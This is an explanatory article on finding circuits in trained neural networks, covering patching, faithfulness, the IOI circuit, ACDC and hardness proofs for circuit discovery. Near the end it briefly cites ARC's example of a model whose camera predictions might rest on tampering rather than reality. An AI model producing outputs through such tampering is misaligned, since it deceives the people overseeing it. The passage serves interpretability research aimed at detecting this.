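# Why circuits in trained neural networks are hard to find, and when a cheap proxy justifies a full mechanistic analysis

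## What is a circuit, and what does it take to find one?

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers have proposed as the cause of one of the network's behaviours. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. Training sets a network's parameters automatically, so nobody designs the algorithm the network uses, and researchers have to recover it by experiment.

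Circuits are hard to find because there are far too many candidates to test each one, and because it is often unclear what would count as the right answer. Researchers therefore tend to begin with a proxy measure, which is a quick estimate of something slow to measure. They screen many parts of the network with it, then run the slow experiments only on the few that score well.

### The network as a graph

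Most circuit research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. The numbers each part produces on a given input are its activations.

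To find a circuit, an analyst first draws this machinery as a graph. The nodes are the components into which the analyst divides the network, which may be neurons, attention heads, or learned features (patterns of activation that correspond to some concept). An edge joins two components when the output of one feeds into the other. Because every component writes to the residual stream and all later components read from it, edges link distant layers as well as adjacent ones. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has only 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, but its graph has about 32,000 edges once it includes the MLPs and treats each head's inputs separately. A circuit is a subset of the components, with the connections between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still uses this definition.

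Before searching for a circuit, the analyst must choose a behaviour to explain, a set of contrasting inputs, a metric that scores the output, and a type of component. A circuit is defined only for a particular behaviour, because a language model uses the same parts to handle grammar, facts and names.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and has to supply "Mary". For contrast, the researchers used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Only the pattern of names changes, so a difference in activations between the two prompts has to do with the names. They measured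 performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (its logit) for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

The circuit an analyst finds depends on the contrasting input and the type of component chosen. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that the contrasting input largely defines the task. If the contrast swaps one name for a random one, the analyst is studying how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name at all. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a small model in which one attention head does different jobs at two token positions, so a graph with a single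 node for that head cannot separate the two jobs.

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

The basic experiment is activation patching. The analyst runs the model on the original ("clean") prompt, replaces one component's activation with the value it had on the contrasting ("corrupted") prompt, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the output changes.

Take an imaginary model in which just three heads contribute to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and their contributions add up:

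| Head | Clean prompt | Contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit difference | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Patching head A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, an effect of 3. Patching B lowers it from 4 to 3, an effect of 1. Patching C changes nothing, since C does the same thing on both prompts.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input, so patching is one form of ablation. The choice of replacement value matters even in this tiny example: setting C to zero raises the logit difference to 4.5, and C now looks important. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that averages and values from other inputs delete only the information that varies between prompts, while zero also deletes whatever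 is constant and can push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used averages over the three-name prompts instead.

Real networks are less tidy than the table because changing an early head alters the inputs of every later component that reads from it. The effects of changing several components therefore seldom add up, and testing components one at a time does not show how a group of them will behave.

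To test a whole circuit, the analyst reverses the procedure, leaving the circuit intact and ablating everything else. Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. A common way to express it is the ratio that Mueller and colleagues use:

faithfulness = (metric with only the circuit intact − corrupted baseline) ÷ (clean metric − corrupted baseline)

The corrupted baseline is the metric's value with every component ablated, which is 0 in the example. With only A intact, the logit difference is 3, so the circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The circuit {A, B} reaches 1. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted baseline, and 1 means it matches the full model on the metric. Scores can exceed 1 because some components push the output away from the right answer, and a circuit without them can outperform the full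 model.

Larger circuits usually score higher on faithfulness, and the entire network scores 1 by definition. Mueller and colleagues therefore compare search methods over a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measure how far the faithfulness curve is from 1. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition between circuit-finding methods, used the same measure.

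Faithfulness alone can mislead. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. They test this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model, then checking that the two still behave alike. A single circuit from the example fails this test, because removing its components breaks it while the full model can still produce the answer with the other circuit. Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing superfluous, and some versions of it are stricter than others. The circuit {A, B, C} in the earlier example is as faithful as {A, B} but fails even a weak version, since C adds nothing.

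### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small solves the IOI task in three steps: it identifies the names in the sentence so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted those 26 into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
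| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name that they attend to |

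The researchers found these heads by hand, working backwards from the output. They mainly used path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. This separates the head's direct effect on a target from effects that pass through other heads. They patched the direct route from every head to the output, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts, and found that a few heads in the last layers had unusually large effects. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those, and repeated this step back towards the input.

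Each new group of heads needed its own investigation. For the name movers, the researchers examined where the heads attended and then tested whether they copied names in general. When they passed an input name through these heads' weights, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they built six more sets of prompts to separate the signal about which name was repeated from the signal about where it first appeared, and found that the position signal mattered more.

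The researchers did not expect to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the same function. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, using a cut-off on effect size that they describe as arbitrary, so which heads count as part of the circuit is partly a matter of convention.

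The circuit on its own reaches 87% of the model's logit difference, a plain fraction that doesn't account for the corrupted baseline. Ablating random subsets of the circuit, or whole classes of heads, revealed no large gap between circuit and model. But a deliberate search for bad cases found a set of heads for which the two differed by 3.09, nearly the model's entire score, so the circuit is incomplete by the researchers' strictest test. The analysis also leaves the MLPs unexplained, although the model fails the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

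It is still one of the most thorough analyses of a natural behaviour in a language model, and researchers continue to use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and there is an existing circuit to compare with. However, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers picked such tasks for their simplicity, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to analyse an arbitrary behaviour.

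### ACDC, the first widely used automated search

Conmy and colleagues noticed that several hand-made analyses had followed the same routine, and that its most laborious part, the long series of patching experiments, could be left to a program. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery or ACDC, starts with the whole graph and removes edges one by one:

1. Begin at the output and take one of the edges that lead into it.
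2. Replace the activation on that edge with its value on the contrasting prompt and run the model.
3. Measure how much further the output has moved from that of the full model. The default measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. If the increase is below a threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Go on to the next edge, and then to the next component back, until the search reaches the input.

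A higher threshold leaves fewer edges in the circuit. Since each decision depends on what the algorithm has already deleted, the order in which it tests the edges can affect the result. Each decision also requires a forward pass, meaning one run of the model on the prompts. Searching the full graph of GPT-2 small takes about 32,000 passes, and a different threshold requires a new search.

ACDC's main result came from a task in which the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the hand-made circuit. On the IOI task, with 50 prompts from a single template and a coarser graph, a run took eight minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor and returned nine heads, all of them among the 26. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges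 sometimes took several hours.

The algorithm also has limits. It found only nine of the 26 heads and missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them but also added heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Conmy and colleagues also found that the algorithm was sensitive to the choice of metric, and they doubted their own benchmark because the circuits found by humans surely contain mistakes.

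Agreement with a manually found circuit is also a weak test because a single missing component can stop a circuit from working, however many of the others it includes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found IOI circuit that includes at least 90% of the components in the manual one but has a faithfulness of 0%.

Within months, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) improved on ACDC by replacing the separate run for each edge with attribution patching, a gradient estimate that covers all edges in two forward passes and one backward pass. Most later methods build on such estimates or use optimisation to learn which edges to remove.

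### The size of the search

Both the manual work and ACDC avoid searching every possible circuit, because there are too many to check. A network with N components has 2 to the power N subsets, and each is a possible circuit. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43 subsets. For 32,000 edges, the number of subsets has more than 9,600 digits. Even testing the completeness of a known 26-head circuit involves about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them.

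Testing single components takes far less computation, but exact tests still need one run per component per prompt. With 100 prompts, the 144 heads need 14,400 runs and the 32,000 edges need 3.2 million. Batching prompts saves time but doesn't change how the total grows. Single tests also miss redundancy, since a head with a working backup seems unimportant when removed alone. Testing all pairs of heads would catch some of these cases, but it would take about a million runs for the same 100 prompts and still miss a function shared among three name mover heads and eight backup heads.

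Because of this arithmetic, analysts divide the work into stages. A score that takes little compute, such as a gradient estimate, ranks all the components at once and suggests where to look. It predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. In a causal test, the analyst runs that experiment by patching or ablating the chosen components and measuring faithfulness. This can show that a set of heads carries the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not what the heads do. An explanation states what each part computes, for instance that a head copies whichever name it attends to. A full mechanistic analysis finds a circuit, tests it by intervention and explains its parts.

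ACDC automates causal testing but does not interpret the nodes it finds. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes this lack of interpretation as the major drawback of automated circuit discovery methods. Barez and colleagues report that software can now write descriptions of individual learned features. These descriptions are hypotheses that need their own tests.

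One such test is to use the circuit to predict new behavior. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, then it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

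## Can any efficient method find the smallest faithful circuit?

A search can be easy even when the number of candidates is huge. A route planner, for example, finds the shortest route between two distant cities without listing every route, because it can build long routes out of short ones. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that circuit discovery has no such shortcut in general. Unless a central conjecture of computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest faithful circuit in every network.

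The proofs concern standalone multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), with single neurons as the components. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last neuron instead outputs only 0 or 1, so a circuit either matches the network on a given input or fails. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to neuron-level searches in language models, but they do not directly cover searches over attention heads.

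### The vocabulary of hard problems

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as N² or N³. Trying every circuit is inefficient because each extra neuron doubles the number of circuits.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if hard to find. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because an efficient algorithm for any one of them would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it (this is the P versus NP question). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

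The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂, contains problems of the form "is there an X that works for every Y?" Even checking a proposed X can be infeasible, because there may be too many Ys to try.

Some hard problems are manageable in practice because their running time grows steeply only with one quantity that is small, such as the network's depth. These problems are called fixed-parameter tractable with respect to that quantity. A problem is inapproximable if no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a near-best answer, such as a circuit at most 10% larger than the smallest.

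### How a small network can hide a hard puzzle

The basic problem in Adolfi and colleagues is to find a sufficient circuit, meaning one within a given size limit that produces the same output as the full network on a given input. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, so the problem is in NP. They proved it is also NP-complete by showing that a known NP-hard problem can be recast as a search for such a circuit.

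The known problem is called clique. Given some dots, some lines between them and a number k, it asks whether there is a group of k dots in which a line joins every pair. Any such puzzle translates into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which is on for the test input.
2. One neuron for each dot, which comes on whenever the input neuron is on.
3. One neuron for each line, which comes on only if the neurons for both of its endpoints are on.
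4. One output neuron, which comes on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 line neurons are on. That is the number of pairs among k dots.

With five dots, A to E, the six lines AB, BC, AC, CD, DE and AE, and k = 3, the network has 13 neurons and outputs 1. An eight-neuron circuit with the same output has to keep the input neuron, the output neuron and three line neurons, which leaves room for three dot neurons. The lines AB, BC and AC fit because they have only three endpoints. The lines CD, DE and AE have four, so a circuit with those lines needs a ninth neuron. The eight-neuron circuit exists only because A, B and C form a clique.

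The same holds for any graph if the size limit is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. An efficient method for finding circuits could therefore also find cliques efficiently. With 1,000 dots and a k of 20, there are about 3 × 10^41 groups of 20 dots to consider, and no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general.

The example also shows why testing neurons one at a time doesn't help. Removing any single dot or line neuron from the 13 leaves the output at 1, so they all look equally unimportant. A search that deletes neurons one by one can therefore make a mistake on its first deletion. If it deletes B first, the lines that still work form the loop AC, CD, DE, AE. Any three of those lines have four endpoints between them, so the search will get stuck at nine neurons.

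### Shallow networks, small circuits and rough answers

The network in this proof has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and connection weights of 0 or 1. The biases and the size of the circuit depend only on k. Adolfi and colleagues could therefore conclude that the problem stays hard even when depth, weights, biases and circuit size are all small at once. (This rests on a second conjecture, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for fixed-parameter problems.)

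Small circuits are hard to find even though there are fewer of them than large ones. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10^33 subsets of ten neurons. Trying them all takes a number of runs that grows roughly as the tenth power of the network's size, and the exponent rises with each neuron added to the circuit. A fixed-parameter algorithm would keep the exponent constant, but the theorem rules one out. The search is tractable if the whole network is small, but only because a program can then try every subset.

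Efficient methods that give approximate answers are harder to rule out. Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation, including algorithms that are right with high probability and algorithms that are right on all but a few cases, and report that the hard versions of the sufficient-circuit problem remain hard under all five. For circuit size, however, their proof rules out only an efficient algorithm that can get arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit. It leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest, for example, which many researchers would be happy to have.

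### From one input to every input

A circuit is locally faithful if it matches the network on one input or a finite list of known inputs, and globally faithful if it matches the network on every possible input. Finding a small globally faithful circuit is Σ₂-complete. The problem is to determine whether some small circuit works for every input, and a network that takes black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 possible inputs.

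The proof again starts from a known puzzle. In every possible situation, at least one condition on a list holds, and the task is to determine whether the same is true of some short selection from the list. Adolfi and colleagues built a network with two neurons for each condition, so that a small globally faithful circuit corresponds to a short selection that still covers every situation.

The difference between the two levels matters in practice. A program can efficiently translate any NP-complete problem into SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and SAT solvers often handle large formulas despite poor worst-case performance. Researchers could try SAT solvers on local circuit searches, but computer scientists expect that no efficient translation into SAT exists for the global version.

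### Other questions about circuits

Researchers don't only look for circuits that work in isolation, and the theorems cover most of the other experiments in common use.

| Query | What it asks | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Can a few neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Ablation | Can removing a few neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
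| Clamping | Can fixing a few neurons at a set value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Can a few neurons, patched from another input, bring about that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Do a few neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
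| Counting | How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. For example, one set of neurons whose removal changes the output is enough to show that a behaviour is not robust. #P is a class of counting problems, and the hardest of them are at least as hard as anything in the polynomial hierarchy. All seven queries remain hard when the network is shallow and the set of neurons in question is small. Clamping is hard even with a single hidden layer.

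The difficulty in breaking a network is doing so with as few neurons as possible. For ablation, clamping and patching, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set of neurons within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size, again assuming the second conjecture. This result on approximation is stronger than the one for sufficient circuits.

The proof that the smallest patch is hard to find uses a classic hard problem called dominating set. The problem is to choose the fewest dots in a graph so that every dot is either chosen or next to a chosen one. In the proof, each neuron in one hidden layer stands for a dot, and patching a set of neurons changes the output only if every dot in the graph is either patched or next to a patched one.

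The necessary-circuit query would be especially useful for behaviours with backup circuits. Ablating one sufficient circuit may have little effect if another can take over, as happened with the name movers in GPT-2 small. A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so ablating it disrupts them all. But whether a circuit is necessary depends on every sufficient circuit in the network, so even checking a proposed one may be infeasible.

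Robustness is easier to compute because the difficulty depends on the size of the group being tested. A program can try every subset of a small group, however large the rest of the network is. The three name movers and eight backup name movers would require testing 2,048 subsets for each prompt. This won't find a circuit, but it can measure the redundancy in a known one.

One query in the set is easy without any such restriction. The task is to find the neurons that respond strongly to every input in one group and weakly to every input in another, such as pictures with and without a dog. A program can do this by running each input once and reading off the activations. It is also easy to check whether silencing any one of these neurons changes the output. The hard queries require choosing neurons in combination.

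Adolfi and colleagues proved that the all-inputs versions of ablation, clamping and patching are at least NP-hard and no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but did not determine where in that range they fall. They conjecture that the gap in difficulty between local (single-input) and global (all-inputs) versions extends to queries beyond sufficient circuits.

### Four strengths of minimality

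A researcher might accept a circuit as free of superfluous parts even if it is not the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four strengths of minimality, all of which require the circuit to be faithful by the researcher's chosen test.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one breaking point, meaning a component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
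- In a locally minimal circuit, every component is a breaking point.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components, large or small, makes it unfaithful.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the network.

They illustrate these with a toy network of six nodes that takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. It combines the nodes' values by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The columns on the right give each node's value for the four possible inputs, with x₁ written first.

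| Node | Computes | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v2 and v3 | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v4 and v5 | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v6 | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | XOR of all six | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

The circuit {v1} is faithful and the empty circuit, which always gives 0, is not, so {v1} is cardinally minimal. The circuit {v2, v4} is also faithful, because combining x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂ leaves x₂. Neither node is enough alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, even though it is twice the size of {v1}.

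The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because removing any single component makes it unfaithful. If we remove v1, the other two cancel and the output is always 0. If we remove only v2 or only v3, the output is x₁ XOR x₂. But removing both v2 and v3 leaves v1, which is faithful on its own, so the circuit is not subset-minimal.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality, the weakest notion, with {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. But this circuit is also locally minimal, because removing v1 gives 0, removing v2 or v3 gives x₁ XOR x₂, and removing v4 or v5 gives x₁. The full set of six nodes is a better example. It is only quasi-minimal, because it has breaking points such as v1, but removing v6 has no effect.

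Sixteen of the 64 subsets of this network's nodes are faithful. The smallest is {v1}, but four of the others are pairs, such as {v2, v4}, that don't contain v1. A search that ends at one of these pairs cannot reach {v1} by removing more nodes, because it has already removed v1.

### Finding a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search

The weakest kind of minimality has one great advantage. Adolfi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a quasi-minimal circuit for given inputs in about log₂ N tests, where N is the number of components:

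1. Put the components in any order, and consider deleting the first m of them. With m = 0 the circuit is the full network, which is faithful. With m = N nothing is left, and the circuit fails.
2. Test the point halfway between the last known success and the first known failure.
3. If the remaining circuit is faithful, mark that point as a success and look further along. If not, mark it as a failure and look further back.
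4. Stop when a success and a failure are next to each other. The successful circuit is the answer, and the one component that separates it from the failure is its breaking point.

Circuits may switch between faithful and unfaithful several times along the order, but at least one faithful circuit must be followed by an unfaithful one, and the search always ends at such a point. The search would take at most eight tests for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and at most 15 for 32,000 edges.

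The circuit that the search returns depends heavily on the order in which it deletes nodes. In the XOR network, suppose it deletes nodes from v1 upwards. Removing v1, v2 and v3 breaks the circuit, and so does removing v1 alone, so the algorithm returns all six nodes with v1 as the breaking point. If it deletes from v6 downwards, it can remove v6, v5 and v4, but removing v3 as well breaks the circuit. It then returns {v1, v2, v3}, which is half the size and has the same formal guarantee.

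Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, such as one based on gradients. A quick score that puts the least important components first can make the circuit much smaller, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

That guarantee is weak, because an entire network is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A researcher who finds a quasi-minimal circuit of 1,000 neurons knows one place to intervene but has no assurance that the other 999 neurons do anything. Knowing that one place may be enough to disable the circuit, but nearly all the work of explaining it remains.

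### What slower searches add

Running more tests can improve on this. Hadad and colleagues analyse a greedy search that goes through the components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. Repeating the pass until no more components can be deleted produces a locally minimal circuit. For N components, this takes about N²/2 tests in the worst case, or 10,440 for 144 heads and roughly 512 million for 32,000 edges. That is still efficient in the technical sense, as long as each test uses a limited number of inputs.

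Subset-minimality is harder to reach, because a greedy search misses components that can be removed only as a group. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a simple network with two identical neurons, one of which adds to the output while the other subtracts the same amount. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, even though removing the pair would change nothing. They also show how to build infinitely many such cases.

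The problem disappears if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single greedy pass of N tests then yields a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit still contained a smaller faithful one. Some component outside the smaller circuit must then have survived its test. But when the search tested that component, the other remaining components included the whole smaller circuit, so they were faithful by monotonicity and the search would have deleted the component.

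Ordinary faithfulness tests are not always monotonic. In the XOR network, {v1} is faithful but {v1, v2} is not. Adding a negative name mover to a language-model circuit that already matches the full model could also make it stop matching. Hadad and colleagues describe stricter tests that are monotonic under certain conditions. For tests that are not monotonic, Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit.

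The smallest circuit can be hard to find even with monotonicity. The clique network is monotonic on its test input because every connection is positive, yet a greedy search could still get stuck at nine neurons when eight are enough.

Researchers can at least estimate how far a circuit is from the smallest. If faithfulness is monotonic and removing a group of components breaks the full network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set with a member in every such group is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding that set is NP-complete too, but even a partial list of groups gives a lower bound on its size. A researcher with a faithful circuit of 20 neurons and a lower bound of 18 would know that the smallest has at most two fewer neurons.

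### Which problem ACDC solves

ACDC makes one test per edge, so it runs in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, it cannot solve the NP-hard queries in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it still produces interesting results because it is well suited to the easier problem of finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some of the useful properties of minimal ones. This would explain complaints that the circuits found by automated searches can fail on new inputs, can contain parts that do nothing, and vary a great deal with the task and the settings.

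The argument fits how the algorithm works, with two qualifications. Hadad and colleagues claim only that a single greedy pass goes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, not that it ends with one, because a component the search keeps early on may become expendable after later deletions. They also assume that the search checks the circuit against the same standard of faithfulness after each deletion. ACDC instead measures how much each deletion adds to the earlier damage, so many small losses can build up into a large one.

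It is also an interpretation of other people's experiments. Adolfi and colleagues did not run ACDC or count the superfluous edges in its circuits. Their theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every network, but they don't establish how often a heuristic succeeds on the networks people train.

### Why a circuit can look faithful and then fail

Adolfi and colleagues attribute the failures on new inputs to the difference between local and global faithfulness. Nearly all circuit research on language models is local. For example, researchers tested the IOI circuit on sentences from a small set of templates.

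Suppose a researcher tests the XOR network only on inputs where x₁ is 0. On those inputs v4 equals x₂, so the circuit {v4} is perfectly faithful, and no smaller circuit is. But {v4} gives the wrong answer on both remaining inputs, and the test results can't distinguish it from {v1}, which is right on every input.

Friedman and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusions" for such cases, in which a simplified model matches the original on the test data but differs from it elsewhere. Adolfi and colleagues say that the difference in complexity between local and global circuits partly explains these illusions. The explanation is only partial because, even without the theorem, agreement on some inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. The theorem shows that no efficient general method can check a proposed circuit against every input. If one existed, finding a small global circuit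 would be in NP, and it would no longer be harder than the local problem. Testing more prompts can therefore show that a circuit is unfaithful, but can't prove that it is faithful unless the prompts cover every case or the network has some structure that the tester can exploit. Hadad and colleagues aim for an intermediate guarantee, which covers small regions around the test inputs.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured the gap in a related problem, removing a model's inputs rather than its neurons. The model was a decision tree that recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but preserving every prediction over all 4.3 billion combinations of values took 15. Simas could establish the second result without running each combination because the tree's branches sort the combinations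 into groups with the same prediction. For a general logic circuit with binary inputs, checking that even one input can be removed without changing the output is coNP-complete.

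## Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

The hardness theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that works on every network, including networks built to hide a clique. The main objection to applying them in practice is that the networks people actually train may be much easier to search.

### The objection step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. The theorems concern the worst case, so a method could still work on most networks.
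2. Training produces only a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible networks.
3. Those networks have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find.
4. Researchers have search methods that exploit this structure, or could develop them.

Few people dispute that the theorems concern the worst case or that trained networks are unusual, but this doesn't necessarily make the circuits in trained networks easy to find. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the network's errors, and nothing in this process directly favours circuits that are easy to find. The question is therefore whether training happens to produce structure that makes the search easier.

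Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might be easier than the worst case. For example, a redundant network has many sufficient circuits, which gives a search more chances to find one, so general-purpose heuristics might work well. But they say the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often give conflicting results and return unfaithful circuits. They also defend studying the worst case first, because researchers know too little about trained networks to say which assumptions would be safe.

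They go further and suggest that worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty. This is harder to accept, because the worst case normally sets an upper bound. We would expect disappointing circuits if trained networks were hard to search, but crude heuristics or weak faithfulness tests could also produce them even if the search were easy.

Ordinary language models show some evidence of helpful structure. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of components as the features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. This is encouraging for researchers who want small circuits, but the sufficient-circuit problem is hard even when the circuit is small.

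### Searching for an explanation during training

Paul Christiano's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) gives a more direct argument for optimism from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. His example is a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. Its internal computation might represent a person in front of the camera, or someone tampering with the camera to show a picture of a person. ARC wants explanations specific enough to distinguish the two.

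The plan has three parts: define "explanation" formally, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether a particular output occurred for the reason given. Christiano expected progress on the definition and the check, but called finding explanations the main technical risk because there was no simple intuitive reason to think it would be feasible. The explanations don't have to be small or understandable to humans, so finding them is less demanding than finding the smallest circuit.

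The case for feasibility goes like this:

1. With a formal definition and a program that verifies explanations, finding one becomes a search with an objective that a computer can easily score.
2. Suppose an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, which for GPT-3 means at most 175 billion. If developers found models by trying parameters at random, finding the explanation the same way would take no longer.
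3. Real training changes a model gradually. If each change to the model requires an equally small change to the explanation, a program can update the two in parallel.
4. An argument that works for a simple step-by-step search can plausibly be extended to gradient descent.

The assumption that explanations are no larger than models is the weak point. Christiano's counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the grid might require a particular pattern of 250 cells.

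Christiano's answer is that gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can explain a strong regularity only if they often arise by chance. In that case, a search that uses as much computation as the simulation will also find them. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. Christiano knew of no clear counterexample, but had no strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case.

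The conjecture is compatible with the hardness theorems because it assumes the searcher has more information. Adolfi and colleagues start from a finished network, while ARC would follow the network through training. For example, someone who builds a network around a clique of their choice knows where the clique is, but someone given only the finished network has to look for it.

ARC now relies heavily on this difference. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by one of its researchers, points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs to any efficient observer. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The post proposes watching training and recording new structure as it forms. It says that ARC does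 not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become sceptical.

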